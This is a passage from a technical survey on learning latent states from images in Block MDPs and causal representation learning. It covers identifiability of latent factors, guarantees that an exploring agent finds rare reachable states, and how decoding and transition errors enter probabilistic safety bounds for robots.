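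Bisimulation with safety labels separates the cracked vial from the intact one, whereas HOMER may merge them. In other cases, bisimulation is coarser. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) describes a room with dirty dishes, where the positions and dirtiness of the dishes matter but the wallpaper doesn't. A bisimulation can merge two rooms that differ only in their wallpaper. HOMER has to distinguish them, because a room with striped wallpaper never leads to an image with plain wallpaper.

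Ideally, the amount of data needed would depend only on the number of bisimulation groups, which can be much smaller than the number of latent states. Amortila and colleagues list achieving this as an open problem, even if the learner knows which latent states belong to the same group. When the latent states are visible, OLIVE needs a number of episodes polynomial in the number of groups. Nobody has extended this result to images, but the trees that Amortila and colleagues use for their lower bounds don't rule out such an extension.

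### Recovering continuous factors

Causal representation learning usually describes the latent state as a list of numbers z = (z₁, …, z_d), called factors, which an unknown function g turns into an observation x = g(z). The aim is to recover each factor separately and learn which factors influence others. *DSReg* by Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) gives the example of a household robot that must slide a cup left without moving a nearby knife. If a learned variable mixes the two objects' positions, a correction meant for the cup can also move the knife.

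Static data don't identify the latent factors, even when the factors are independent. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019). Hyvärinen and Pajunen worked on nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of recovering independent factors from a nonlinear mixture.

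A rotation shows the problem. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent factors with standard Gaussian distributions, and define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These mixtures are also independent and standard Gaussian. Since u determines z, some other function turns u into exactly the same images. We therefore can't tell from any number of images whether the true factors are the two positions or the mixtures. The argument also works for other continuous distributions, because we can stretch each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate, and then undo the stretching.

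Additional structure can rule out the mixtures:

- **Time.** Suppose z₁ has a correlation of 0.9 between successive steps and z₂ has a correlation of 0.5. Then u₁ at one step has a correlation of (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2 with u₂ at the next, so the mixtures don't evolve independently. If both factors changed at the same speed, this correlation would be zero and the mixtures would pass the test.
- **Auxiliary variables.** The identifiable variational autoencoder, or iVAE (Khemakhem and colleagues, 2020), uses an extra observed variable, such as the time of day. If the variance of z₁ rises from 1 to 4 in the afternoon and that of z₂ stays at 1, u₁ and u₂ have a covariance of 1.5 in the afternoon and are no longer independent.
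- **Interventions.** If someone holds the cup still while the knife moves, z₁ is constant but u₁ and u₂ both vary. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) uses this by requiring one learned variable to stay constant in such data.

CITRIS (Lippe and colleagues, 2022) combines temporal data with interventions. Several factors may change at once, but the learner must know which ones were intervened on. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) allows a general nonlinear g and unknown targets. It proves perfect recovery from two interventions per factor, even if the learner doesn't know which two datasets come from interventions on the same factor.

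### A theorem about interventions

*Beyond identifiability* by Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) gives an identifiability theorem for linear models, along with error bounds for finite data. The model is

Z = AᵀZ + ν and X = BZ,

where Z contains the d factors and X the observed variables. The matrix A describes how the factors influence one another, without cycles, and the noise terms in ν are independent. Each intervention holds an unknown set of factors constant. The theorem makes three assumptions:

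1. The columns of B are linearly independent, so X determines Z once B is known.
2. The learner has data without interventions. For any two factors, some intervention holds the first constant but not the second, and another does the reverse.
3. In the data without interventions, the noise has two settings. The ratio between a factor's noise variances in the two settings is different for every factor.

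The distribution of the data then determines the factors, the matrix B, the graph of influences and the targets of each intervention. The names and scales of the factors remain arbitrary, as do the scales of B's columns.

The proof recovers B by finding which directions of variation disappear when a factor is held fixed. Suppose the factors are the positions of a cup, a knife and a lamp. When someone holds the knife still, X varies only in the directions that belong to the cup and the lamp. When someone holds the lamp still, X varies only in the directions that belong to the cup and the knife. The two sets have one direction in common, which belongs to the cup. Once B is known, the third assumption makes it possible to recover the graph.

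Holding several factors constant at once reduces the number of interventions needed to satisfy the second assumption. For 1,000 factors, 13 well-chosen interventions can be enough, whereas 1,000 would be needed if each intervention acted on a single factor.

With n samples in total, p observed variables and at most r factors free to vary under any intervention, the typical error in a column of B is of the order

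√(r log(pn) / n),

provided that B and the factors' covariances are well behaved. The number of observed variables enters this rate only through a logarithm. Halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

*Sample Complexity of Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Acartürk, Varıcı and colleagues, 2024) gave the first finite-sample bounds for learning from interventions; all earlier guarantees had assumed infinite data. The bounds allow nonlinear influences between factors, and interventions that change a factor's behavior without holding it constant. But they require one intervention for every factor, and each recovered factor may still contain a contribution from its direct causes. The bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 16.

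Both results assume that observations are linear in the factors, which is false for camera images. If a cup moves twice as far, the pixels don't change by twice as much. The results might apply to an array of simple sensors, or to features from another network if someone could show that those features are linear in the factors.

### Joint-embedding world models

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) encodes an observation as a vector and learns to predict the vector of a related observation, such as the next video frame, without reconstructing the image. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that a JEPA that predicts perfectly will still do so if we apply any invertible linear map to all its vectors and adjust the predictor to match. The plain training objective therefore isn't enough to identify individual factors.

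LeJEPA, a recent variant, also pushes the vectors toward a standard Gaussian distribution. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that this can remove every ambiguity except a rotation or reflection. They assume that the factors z are independent and standard Gaussian, and that the next state is

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. Let h(z) be the vector that the encoder gives to the image of z. If h(z) is also standard Gaussian, the average squared distance between successive vectors is at least 2(1 − ρ)d. It reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz for a rotation or reflection Q.

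The reason is that nonlinear functions of z are harder to predict than linear ones. If ρ = 0.9, the correlation between successive steps is 0.9 for a linear function of the factors, 0.81 for a purely quadratic one, and 0.73 for a purely cubic one. Any nonlinear part of the encoder therefore increases the loss. The rotation remains undetermined because all factors change at the same speed.

Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent factors, additive noise and an unchanging distribution, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee. This is a serious restriction for safety, because the state of a door that is either open or closed isn't Gaussian, and the distribution of states changes over time if a robot can break permanently.

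If the loss exceeds its minimum by δ and the vectors have exactly the right covariance, the expected squared distance between h(z) and Qz is at most D + D², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)). For δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.06 when ρ = 0.9 but 0.76 when ρ = 0.99, so it is much weaker when successive frames hardly differ. The bound concerns the true average loss, so it doesn't show how many frames are enough.

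A rotation matters less for safety than a merger because it loses no information. Suppose an accident occurs when the knife passes a certain line. The knife's position is a linear function of the learned vector, so d images with known knife positions and linearly independent vectors determine this function exactly. After a merger, no function of the learned state can distinguish the states that were merged.

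Zheng and colleagues remove the rotation without labels by looking at which observed variables each factor affects. Suppose the cup affects 100 pixels and the knife affects 150 others, which makes 250 links between factors and pixels. Replacing the two positions with u₁ and u₂ makes 500 links, because both affect all 250 pixels. DSReg chooses the rotation with the fewest links. Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers every factor up to its sign and name if no two factors affect exactly the same set of variables and their effects don't cancel in a systematic way.

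The first condition may fail for ordinary video. A factor counts as affecting a pixel if it changes that pixel in a non-negligible share of situations. If the cup and the knife can each appear anywhere in the picture, both affect every pixel. The condition is more plausible when objects stay in separate parts of the scene.

### What actions add

Zhang, Guan and colleagues extend the theory to models that predict the effects of actions. Their latent state follows

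z′ = Az + Ba + ξ,

where a is the action and ξ is Gaussian noise. They prove that the best encoder and predictor together recover the state and its average response to every action, up to one rotation or reflection. This requires two conditions on the data.

One condition of the theorem is that even the least predictable direction of the state must be easier to predict than any nonlinear function of the state. If the state and action predict at most 95% of the variance in any direction, they may predict up to 0.95², or about 90%, of the variance in a nonlinear function, so every direction must be more than 90% predictable. The theorem doesn't cover a world with a slow cart and a jittery arm, where the arm is only 60% predictable, because a nonlinear function of the cart's position may be easier to predict than the arm.

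The other condition is that actions must vary in every direction even when the state is the same. If a driver always brakes equally hard at a given distance, a model can't learn from the data what harder braking would do. When the variation is small but not zero, a model can have a low training error and still be badly wrong about unusual actions. Zhang, Guan and colleagues prove that the error on such actions, relative to the training error, can grow in inverse proportion to the variation in the direction where actions vary least.

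*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical 15-million-parameter model of this kind, trained on a single graphics processor in a few hours. The model combines next-vector prediction with the Gaussian constraint, and probes of its vectors recover physical quantities. This agrees with the theory but doesn't establish that the theorems' assumptions hold in the tasks tested.

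### How the two traditions compare

| Result | Latent state | Source of data | Remaining ambiguity | Finite-sample bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues (PCID) | Discrete | Own exploration | Names | Yes |
| Misra and colleagues (HOMER) | Discrete | Own exploration | Names, inseparable states | For the policies |
| Acartürk and colleagues | Continuous | One intervention per factor | Names, scales, direct causes | Yes, linear observations |
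| Lee, Jin and Aragam | Continuous | Interventions on several factors | Names, scales | Yes, linear observations |
| Klindt and colleagues | Gaussian | Pairs of successive observations | Rotation or reflection | No |
| Zhang, Guan and colleagues | Gaussian | Given data with varied actions | Rotation or reflection | No |

Algorithms for Block MDPs collect their own data. PCID and HOMER take random actions from every state in their covers, so they create the variation in actions that Zhang, Guan and colleagues have to assume. Most causal methods start from data that someone else collected, and their theorems specify what those data must contain. The advantage of causal methods is that they describe large state spaces compactly. A Block MDP would need 64 million separate latent states to represent six factors with 20 possible values each.

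*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* connects the two traditions by treating several environments as parts of one large MDP. For example, kitchens with different wallpaper become separate regions with no path between them, but a bisimulation can still group their matching states. The differences between kitchens help show which features matter, much as interventions do. An agent exploring one kitchen can't create these differences if none of its actions change the wallpaper.

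## Can an explorer know that it has found every reachable state?

A learned model may describe each of its states correctly and still lack a reachable state, such as one in which accidents happen. A developer could make three claims about what the agent has found. Coverage means that the agent has a good policy for reaching every state that some policy reaches with probability at least ε. Completeness means that it has found every reachable state, however rare. A correct count means that each state in the model stands for exactly one latent state, with none merged or split. With enough data, an algorithm can guarantee coverage if the user supplies a few facts about the environment. Completeness and a correct count need stronger facts, and data can't confirm them.

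### How coverage passes from level to level

The proofs for PCID, HOMER and MusIK all work by induction over the levels. Every episode begins at the first level, so the agent needs no policy to get there. Suppose it has a good policy cover for level h − 1. Every route to a state at level h passes through some state at level h − 1 and ends with an action taken there. The agent uses its cover to reach all of those states and tries every action in them, so it can't overlook a route.

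In the lock, the agent picks the best policy for a given state a third of the time and any given action a quarter of the time. If the cover is exact, each state at the next level appears in the data at least 1/12 as often as it would under its own best policy. PCID's sample sizes rely on this bound. Du and colleagues set the number of images it clusters per level at MK/η_min, up to logarithmic factors, where M is the largest number of states at a level, K is the number of actions, and η_min is the reach probability of the hardest state to reach. This is roughly enough images to see every state once. The formula gives 13 images for the stochastic lock, and would give 1,200 if η_min were 0.01.

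Coverage implies completeness if η_min is positive and the user knows a lower bound on it, because the user can then set ε below that bound so that no reachable state falls under the threshold. PCID's theorem also gives a correct count, because it assumes a positive margin γ. MusIK needs neither condition, so Mhammedi and colleagues guarantee only coverage.

### What the user must know in advance

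| Algorithm | Number of states | Other facts about the environment | States the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCID | Upper bound per level | Positive η_min and γ | All reachable states, matched one to one |
| HOMER | Upper bound on inseparable groups | Lower bound on η_min | All reachable states |
| MusIK | S | None | Those some policy reaches with probability at least ε |
| PCE | S | None | Those some policy reaches with probability above ε |

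All four also require realizability.

Data can show that a bound on the number of states is too low, but can't confirm that it is high enough. If the user expected at most three states at a level, finding four clearly separate groups of images refutes the bound. If the agent finds only three, a fourth state may still lie where it has never been. η_min is hard to check for the same reason. A developer can use PCID's transition table to estimate how often the best policy reaches each state in the model, but the smallest estimate may be too high, because the states that would make η_min small are the ones missing from the table. Realizability can also fail unnoticed, since a decoder class may contain a function that fits all the data but none that also decodes images from the missing states.

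A user can guard against missing states by assuming many states and a small η_min, but the guarantee then requires more data. Misra and colleagues' bound for HOMER contains a term proportional to N⁸/η³, where N and η are the user's guesses for the number of groups and the minimum reachability. Doubling N multiplies this term by 256, and halving η multiplies it by 8.

Guessing too few states is worse than guessing too many. On the stochastic lock with 20 levels, Du and colleagues varied the number of clusters, k, and the number of episodes per level, n. PCID did best with k = 3 and n = 300. It failed when either was too small, but its performance declined only gradually when either was too large.

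The code used in this test also reduces k and tries again if any cluster has fewer than 30 images. With n = 300, a state needs a tenth of the data to keep its own cluster. At most levels of the lock, each good state makes up about a sixth of the data, or 50 images, so the rule does no harm. With n = 100, each would have about 17 images and the code would merge clusters, which may be partly why small values of n fail. The rule sensibly removes spurious clusters, but it also removes rare states. A state that appears in one episode in 10,000 would need about 300,000 episodes to collect 30 images, and if the limit rose in proportion to the data, its share would still be far too small.

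PCE, the algorithm from *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, runs for a fixed number of rounds, SH, instead of stopping when it finds nothing new. In each round, it also discards the cover for any level where that cover has more than S policies. If the user's S is too small, PCE may therefore discard a correct cover.

No method in this group infers the number of states without some other assumption. PCID's original clustering rule counts the clusters, but its distance threshold depends on M, K and γ. OLIVE can start with a small guess for the number of states and double it, because it aims for a near-optimal policy for one reward. It may find such a policy even if it has missed many states, so its success doesn't show that it has found them all. When the guess is too high, the learner may split one state into two, which wastes data. Merging two states is more dangerous because it can hide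 an unsafe one, as with the cracked vial.

### One visit in 10,000 episodes

Suppose that the best policy for some state reaches it with probability 0.0001 per episode. Even if the agent runs exactly this policy for 10,000 episodes, it misses the state with probability

(1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 37%.

If each episode reaches a state with probability p, seeing it at least once with confidence 1 − δ takes about ln(1/δ)/p episodes. For 99% confidence, that is about 46,000 episodes here. But an explorer doesn't know which policy is best for reaching a state it has never seen. If it uses the best policy in only 1% of its episodes, and the other policies never reach the state, it needs about 4.6 million episodes.

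However many episodes an agent runs, it will almost certainly miss a state if the probability of reaching that state is small enough. To guarantee that the agent has found every reachable state, we therefore need an assumption that rules out such small probabilities. Statistical model checking, which estimates from simulated runs how likely a system is to satisfy a property, has the same problem. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with a coin in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. If someone keeps tossing the coin, the probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads is possible at all and 0 if it isn't, but no finite run of tails can show which is the case.

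The usual remedy is to assume a lower bound p_min on every nonzero transition probability. If p_min is 0.01, an action can have at most 100 different outcomes. After 917 tries in the same state, the probability of having missed any of them is below 1%. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) take p_min as an input in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* and, unlike some earlier methods, don't need the number of states. They consider the bound a light assumption in many applications. In models of chemical reactions, for example, bounds on the reaction rates are typically known. The assumption is harder to defend for a robot, because nobody knows a lower bound on the probability that a cable will break during the next step.

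A bound p_min on the probability of single transitions is also much weaker than a bound on η_min. If a state can be reached only through five successive outcomes of probability 0.01, and no action makes any of them more likely, the agent reaches it on average once in 10 billion episodes. An agent that knows p_min can eventually find every state, but it may take far too long.

### What the missing states can do

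An explorer that meets a guarantee with ε = 0.001 may miss several states, each of which some policy reaches almost once in 1,000 episodes. A single policy may reach each of them that often. For example, if one action leads to 20 missed states, each with probability just under 0.001, a policy that takes this action reaches a missed state in almost 2% of episodes.

Jin and colleagues choose their threshold with this sum in mind. They ignore a state at a given step if every policy reaches it at that step with probability below ε/(2SH²), where ε is now the permitted loss of reward. With S = H = 10 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is 0.000005. There are 100 combinations of state and step, so no policy reaches an ignored one in more than 0.05% of episodes. An episode's reward is at most 10, which limits the average loss to 0.005, or half of ε. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*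 (2026) similarly bounds the total probability of visiting insignificant combinations of state, action and step, and the bound holds for every policy at once. For safety, such a total is more useful than a separate limit for each state.

These bounds also hold if an adversary chooses the policy. Someone who takes over the robot can't reach a missing state more often than the best policy for it does, unless they also change the environment. A longer deployment does increase the risk. If a policy reaches a missing state with probability p in each episode, and the episodes are independent, the probability of at least one visit in n episodes is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

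| Probability per episode | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes | 1 million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

To keep the probability of any visit during the whole deployment below 1%, p must be below about 0.01/n. Ruling out a larger p with 99% confidence takes about 460n test episodes without a visit. The developer therefore needs about 460 times as many test episodes as the system will run in deployment, even if the tests use exactly the deployed policy and someone can recognise the dangerous state. For 1,000 robots that each complete 100 episodes a day for a year, this is about 17 billion test episodes. Testing alone is a realistic way to rule out rare states only when the deployment is short or the tests can run in a fast simulator.

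### Stopping when no policy escapes

An agent that can see the states has a better way to decide when to stop. In two algorithms from 2002, Kearns and Singh's E3 and Brafman and Tennenholtz's R-max, a state counts as known once the agent has tried every action there m times. The agent then plans with a model that merges all other states into a single "unknown" state. E3 explicitly looks for a policy likely to escape from the known states. R-max gives the unknown state the highest possible reward, which has much the same effect.

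If some policy escapes with probability greater than ε, the agent runs it. Each escape lets the agent try an action it hasn't tried often enough. There can be at most SAm such tries, so exploration takes no more than about SAm/ε episodes. With 50 states, four actions, m = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 20 million episodes. The agent can stop once no policy escapes with probability greater than ε. The limit ε applies to all the unknown states together, so the 20 rare states in the earlier example could not add up to 2% if ε were 0.01.

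The test is only as accurate as the estimated transitions. Suppose the agent has tried an action 1,000 times in one state and always arrived in the same next state. With 99% confidence, the probability of ending up elsewhere is below about 0.46%. If every step of a 20-step episode carries that much risk, the agent could still leave the known states in almost 9% of episodes. To reduce the risk per episode to 0.1%, it would have to try each action about 92,000 times in each state, and more to be confident about all the actions at once.

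Repeated checking also makes confidence intervals less reliable. A 99% confidence interval is wrong 1% of the time if the developer fixes the number of samples beforehand. If the developer instead recalculates it after every batch and stops at the first good result, each check adds another chance of error. Kueffner and colleagues show that for common kinds of interval, some stopping rules return a wrong interval with probability 1. They report that most earlier work on model checking for unknown MDPs made this mistake, which invalidates its correctness proofs. They instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. Their tool needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best one.

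Jin and colleagues don't need an escape test because their agent starts with a list of all the states. For each state and step, it sets an artificial reward for being there, runs a standard learning algorithm, and keeps the policies that the algorithm tried. It then collects data with policies randomly chosen from these. The data contain every action in every significant state at least 1/(2SAH) as often as any policy could produce it. In their example, where one state is unreachable and another can be reached with a probability of only one in a million, a threshold of 0.00001 means the guarantee covers neither. Jin and colleagues note that R-max without a reward visits the whole state space, but needs far more episodes than their method.

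With camera images, the agent has no list of states and can't easily tell when it has escaped. Almost every image is new, including those from familiar states. A decoder only assigns labels it already has, so it may label an image from an undiscovered state as a known one. The estimated escape probability could then be zero even though the agent escapes in every episode. This problem is less severe with a finite list of possible observations, as in the setting of van Vuren and colleagues, because the agent can at least count those that haven't appeared yet.

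### Estimating the probability of something new

Statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed without knowing what is missing. This quantity, called the missing mass, is the total probability of all outcomes that don't appear in the sample. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem of estimating it to work by Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Biologists now use such estimates to decide how many more genomes to sequence in search of unknown genetic variants.

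The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be new is the number of outcomes that appear exactly once, divided by the sample size. For example, if an agent records its final state in 10,000 independent episodes and three states appear exactly once, the estimated probability that the next episode ends in a new state is 3/10,000. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain why this works. An observation whose outcome appears nowhere else in the sample would have been new to an agent that had seen only the other observations. The estimate is the fraction of observations in the sample that are new in this sense.

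The reasoning fails for successive steps of one long run, because neighboring observations are not independent. Suppose a robot moves among a million rooms. At each step it stays where it is with probability 99%, and otherwise goes to a random room. In 10,000 steps it sees only about 100 rooms, so the missing mass is more than 99.9%. But it usually stays in a room for many steps, so few rooms appear exactly once and the Good–Turing estimate is below 1% on average. Pananjady and colleagues correct this by removing a window of neighboring observations along with each one they test. The mean squared error of their estimator is about T/n, up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the length of the run and T is roughly the number of steps until the current state is nearly independent of the starting state. This rate doesn't depend on the number of states. Even with T = 1 and n = 10,000, it allows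 a typical error of about 0.01, which is too large to rule out an unseen state with probability 0.0001.

Independent episodes avoid the need for a window, but the estimate still applies only to the policy that collected the data. If that policy never opens a door, the missing mass can be zero even though another policy would find a new state behind the door every time. With a good cover for the previous level, the estimate can be extended to other policies to a limited extent. In the lock, choosing a random policy from an exact cover and then acting randomly reaches any set of states at the next level at least 1/12 as often as any other policy does. A missing mass of 0.0003 in these data therefore means that no policy reaches an unseen state at that level in more than 0.36% of episodes. This argument requires a complete cover at the previous level, so it can't establish completeness from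 the beginning.

It also requires the agent to recognise a new state. If the agent counts images, nearly all of them appear exactly once, so the estimate correctly predicts that the next image will be new. If the agent counts decoded states, it misses any new state that the decoder mistakes for an old one.

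## How does decoding error enter a safety bound?

Even after an explorer has found every state that matters and its decoder is right on nearly every image, an engineer may want a verification-grade guarantee. This is a bound on the probability of an unsafe event in the real system, with every assumption stated and every error counted. A small decoding error can matter because the robot decodes a new image at every step and may act on any mistake.

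### What a verifier needs

A verifier works with a finite model, which consists of a list of states and a table of transition probabilities. A program called a probabilistic model checker can then compute the probability that a policy reaches an unsafe state within H steps. To apply this result to the real system, the verifier also needs a label that marks each state as safe or unsafe, and a bound on the difference between the model and that system that holds for every policy under consideration.

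An accurate model does not make up for missing safety labels. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system with two physical quantities and an encoder that keeps only one of them, which the model predicts perfectly. The other stays at zero in one run, but in another it starts slightly above zero and grows until the system is unsafe. Both runs produce the same latent states and actions, so no monitor that receives only these can tell the runs apart. The cracked vial that a learner merges with intact ones is a discrete version of this problem.

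If a latent state contains both safe and unsafe situations, the verifier can label the whole state unsafe. The bound remains valid but overstates the risk. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures this overstatement by the share of safe transitions that fall in the same cell of the latent space as an unsafe one. Sometimes the camera doesn't show the relevant quantity at all, such as temperature in a cooking task (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*).

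### The error budget

Assume every latent state is correctly labeled safe or unsafe. Let ε_f be the largest fraction of any state's images that the decoder gets wrong. Let ε_p be the largest total variation distance between the model's next-state probabilities and the true ones, over all discovered states and actions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it is half the L1 distance that Du and colleagues use for their ε_p. Let u be the highest probability with which any policy under consideration enters an undiscovered state during an episode. Then ε_p only has to cover moves between discovered states.

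For every policy that acts on decoded states, the real and modeled probabilities of reaching an unsafe state within H steps differ by at most

H(ε_f + ε_p) + u.

The proof uses a coupling, which runs the real system and the model side by side with shared random numbers so that they stay in the same state for as long as possible. Both start in the same state. Suppose both are in state s at some later step. The model's policy receives s, while the real system's policy receives a state decoded from an image. The decoded state is correct with probability at least 1 − ε_f, and when it is, both policies take the same action.

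The two next-state distributions overlap in at least 1 − ε_p of their probability. For example, if the true probabilities of two outcomes are 0.90 and 0.10 and the model has 0.88 and 0.12, the overlap is 0.88 + 0.10 = 0.98. With shared random numbers, both systems can therefore move to the same state 98% of the time. Leaving aside undiscovered states, the two systems separate at each step with probability at most ε_f + ε_p, so they separate within H steps with probability at most H(ε_f + ε_p). If they never separate, either both reach an unsafe state or neither does.

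Du and colleagues bound the effect of decoding errors on the probability of reaching a given state by 2Hε_f. The coupling halves this bound but can't tighten it much more. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that with a transition error of ε_p per step, the state distributions of the model and the real system still overlap by at least (1 − ε_p)^H after H steps, and that the resulting bound on values is the best possible. For example, if the model treats a safe state as permanent but the real system leaves it for an unsafe one with probability ε_p per step, the risks differ by exactly 1 − (1 − ε_p)^H. For 50 steps and an error of 0.0002, this is 0.00995, compared with 0.01 from the simple sum Hε_p. The exact formula helps only when errors are large. At 2% per step over the same 50 steps, it gives 64%, while the sum gives a useless 100%.

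### Why one decoding bound covers every policy

The verifier's bound is meant to cover policies that nobody has run yet. This is possible in a Block MDP because the emission rule draws each image afresh from the current latent state. A policy can affect which states the robot visits, but not how images are drawn in each state. An error rate measured for each state under one policy therefore holds under every policy.

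This argument doesn't require perfect decodability. The sensor that is wrong 1% of the time has ε_f = 0.01. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, also assume that the environment draws a new disturbance at every step. They estimate a vision system's error rates separately for each group of true states and give the results to a model checker. They don't have to estimate transitions because they already know how the system moves.

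A bound on the highest risk under any policy needs no term for the deployed decoder's errors. Any policy that acts on images reaches each latent state exactly as often as some randomized policy that acts on latent states. The highest risk in the model plus Hε_p + u is therefore an upper bound on the risk of every policy that acts on images. But this bound is often too pessimistic to be useful, because in many systems a policy chosen to cause an accident can do so.

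### When the policy matters again

The argument can fail if the background persists from one image to the next. Suppose a delivery van stands outside the window throughout 1% of episodes, and the decoder misreads room B whenever the van is visible. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) proves that the agent's own state and the background stay independent under policies that ignore the background, so for these policies the error rate in room B is 1%. But if a policy sends the robot to room B only when the van is visible, the error rate there is 100%. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes such spurious correlations as the main challenge of learning with exogenous noise.

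The budget still covers policies that act only on the decoded state. Until the first decoding error, such a policy behaves as if it ignored the background, so the probability of any decoding error in an episode is at most H times the average error rate. The budget doesn't cover the dispatcher, or a network that also reads the pixels directly. Persistent backgrounds also make test data less informative. If an engineer photographs room B 30,000 times in one afternoon and no van comes, the decoder may pass the test with no errors.

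Moving the camera slightly changes the emission rule but not the rooms or the transitions between them, so the transition table and ε_p remain valid. But every image is now new, so the old ε_f no longer applies. Peper and colleagues handle a changed environment by collecting new data with known true states, then computing how likely the new error rates are to lie within the old confidence intervals. They summarize these probabilities by the median over all states, which is less sensitive to states with little data. The median is too lenient for a safety bound, because it can be high even if the old intervals are wrong for almost half of the states.

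A decoder may also be accurate only on average over its training data. A new policy can then mostly encounter images that the decoder gets wrong, as can happen in regression with an imperfect function class. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the simulation lemma for average errors, with an extra term for the difference between the evaluated policy and the one that collected the data.

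PCID limits this problem by collecting data with its policy cover. Du and colleagues prove that every state then makes up at least η_min/(2MK) of the data at its level, where M is the maximum number of states per level and K is the number of actions. The error for any state is therefore at most 2MK/η_min times the average error. This factor is 27 for the stochastic lock, but 40,000 for a system with M = 50, K = 4 and η_min = 0.01.

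*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) divides a permitted failure probability δ over T steps, allowing δ/T per step. It sets its error bounds with conformal prediction, which ranks the model's errors on held-out data and takes a high quantile as the limit. The guarantee assumes that errors during operation are exchangeable with the held-out ones, which roughly means that they come from the same distribution. A policy can violate this assumption by leading the robot into situations that differ from those in the held-out data.

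### What a tolerance of 1% costs

Suppose H = 50 and the model's risk must be within 0.01 of the real risk. Even if there are no undiscovered states, ε_f + ε_p can be at most 2 × 10^−4, or 10^−4 each if split equally.

To certify ε_f, an engineer can test the decoder on labeled images from each state. If it makes no errors on about 30,000 images from one state, the engineer can rule out an error rate above 10^−4 for that state with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for finding a rare state. Testing 50 states this way takes 1.5 million images, or about 3.5 million if the 95% confidence must hold for all states at once.

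To pass the test reliably, a decoder needs a true error rate well below the one being certified. A decoder with an error rate of exactly 10^−4 would get through 30,000 images without an error only 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 10^−5 would do so about 74% of the time. Allowing one error raises the number of images needed to about 47,000. The labels must also be extremely accurate, since a person who mislabels one image in 1,000 would produce about 30 apparent errors in 30,000 images.

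Transitions can take far more tries to estimate. If an action always leads to the same next state, 30,000 tries are again enough. But if it has two outcomes with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, estimating them to within 10^−4 with 95% confidence takes about 35 million tries. The general inequality that Du and colleagues use gives about a billion tries for three possible outcomes. A robot that makes one try per second would need about 13 months for 35 million tries, and about 220 years for 50 states with four such actions each.

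The number of labeled images grows as 1/ε_f and the number of tries as 1/ε_p², so splitting the error equally between ε_f and ε_p is probably not the best choice. With ε_f = 10^−5 and ε_p = 1.9 × 10^−4, each state needs 300,000 labeled images, but each action needs only about 10 million tries.

Decoding errors enter the budget a second time if the learner estimates transitions from decoded states. Suppose a state supplies 1% of the data, and the decoder wrongly assigns one in 10,000 images from the other states to it. These images then make up about 1% of those assigned to the state. The estimated transition probabilities could be off by about 0.01, a hundred times the permitted error, and more data would not reduce this bias. Du and colleagues therefore require ε_f to be at most ε_pη_min/(10M²), with ε_p measured as an L1 distance. For the stochastic lock and the equal split, this limit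 is 2 × 10^−6, 50 times stricter than the budget for the deployed decoder.

If the engineer cares about only one fixed policy, testing it directly takes much less work. After 300 independent episodes without an accident, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the policy's risk is below 1%, without a decoder or transition table. A model is worth the extra work when there are many policies to check, including ones designed after data collection ends.

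### The missing labels

The learner can't run the test with 30,000 images because it never observes the latent states. PCID's theorem guarantees a small ε_f without labels, but only if its assumptions hold and the learner collects the required number of episodes, which is billions per level even for the simple stochastic lock. After a shorter run, the engineer has no bound on the decoder's error rate.

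Some checks work without labels. If two separately trained decoders disagree on 1% of images after the engineer has matched their state names, at least one is wrong on at least 0.5%. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both may have merged the same states. When transitions are deterministic, repeating an action sequence always leads to the same latent state, so the decoder should give all the final images the same value. A decoder that gives every image the same value would also pass this check, so the engineer also needs sequences known to end in different states.

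Labels can also come from a simulator or extra sensors, as in the hindsight observability setting of Amortila and colleagues. Nath and colleagues use a simulator to render images of chosen situations and label them with the simulator's own safety rule. This provides many examples of unsafe states without real accidents. However, a real camera differs from the simulated one, so the ε_f measured on rendered images no longer applies.

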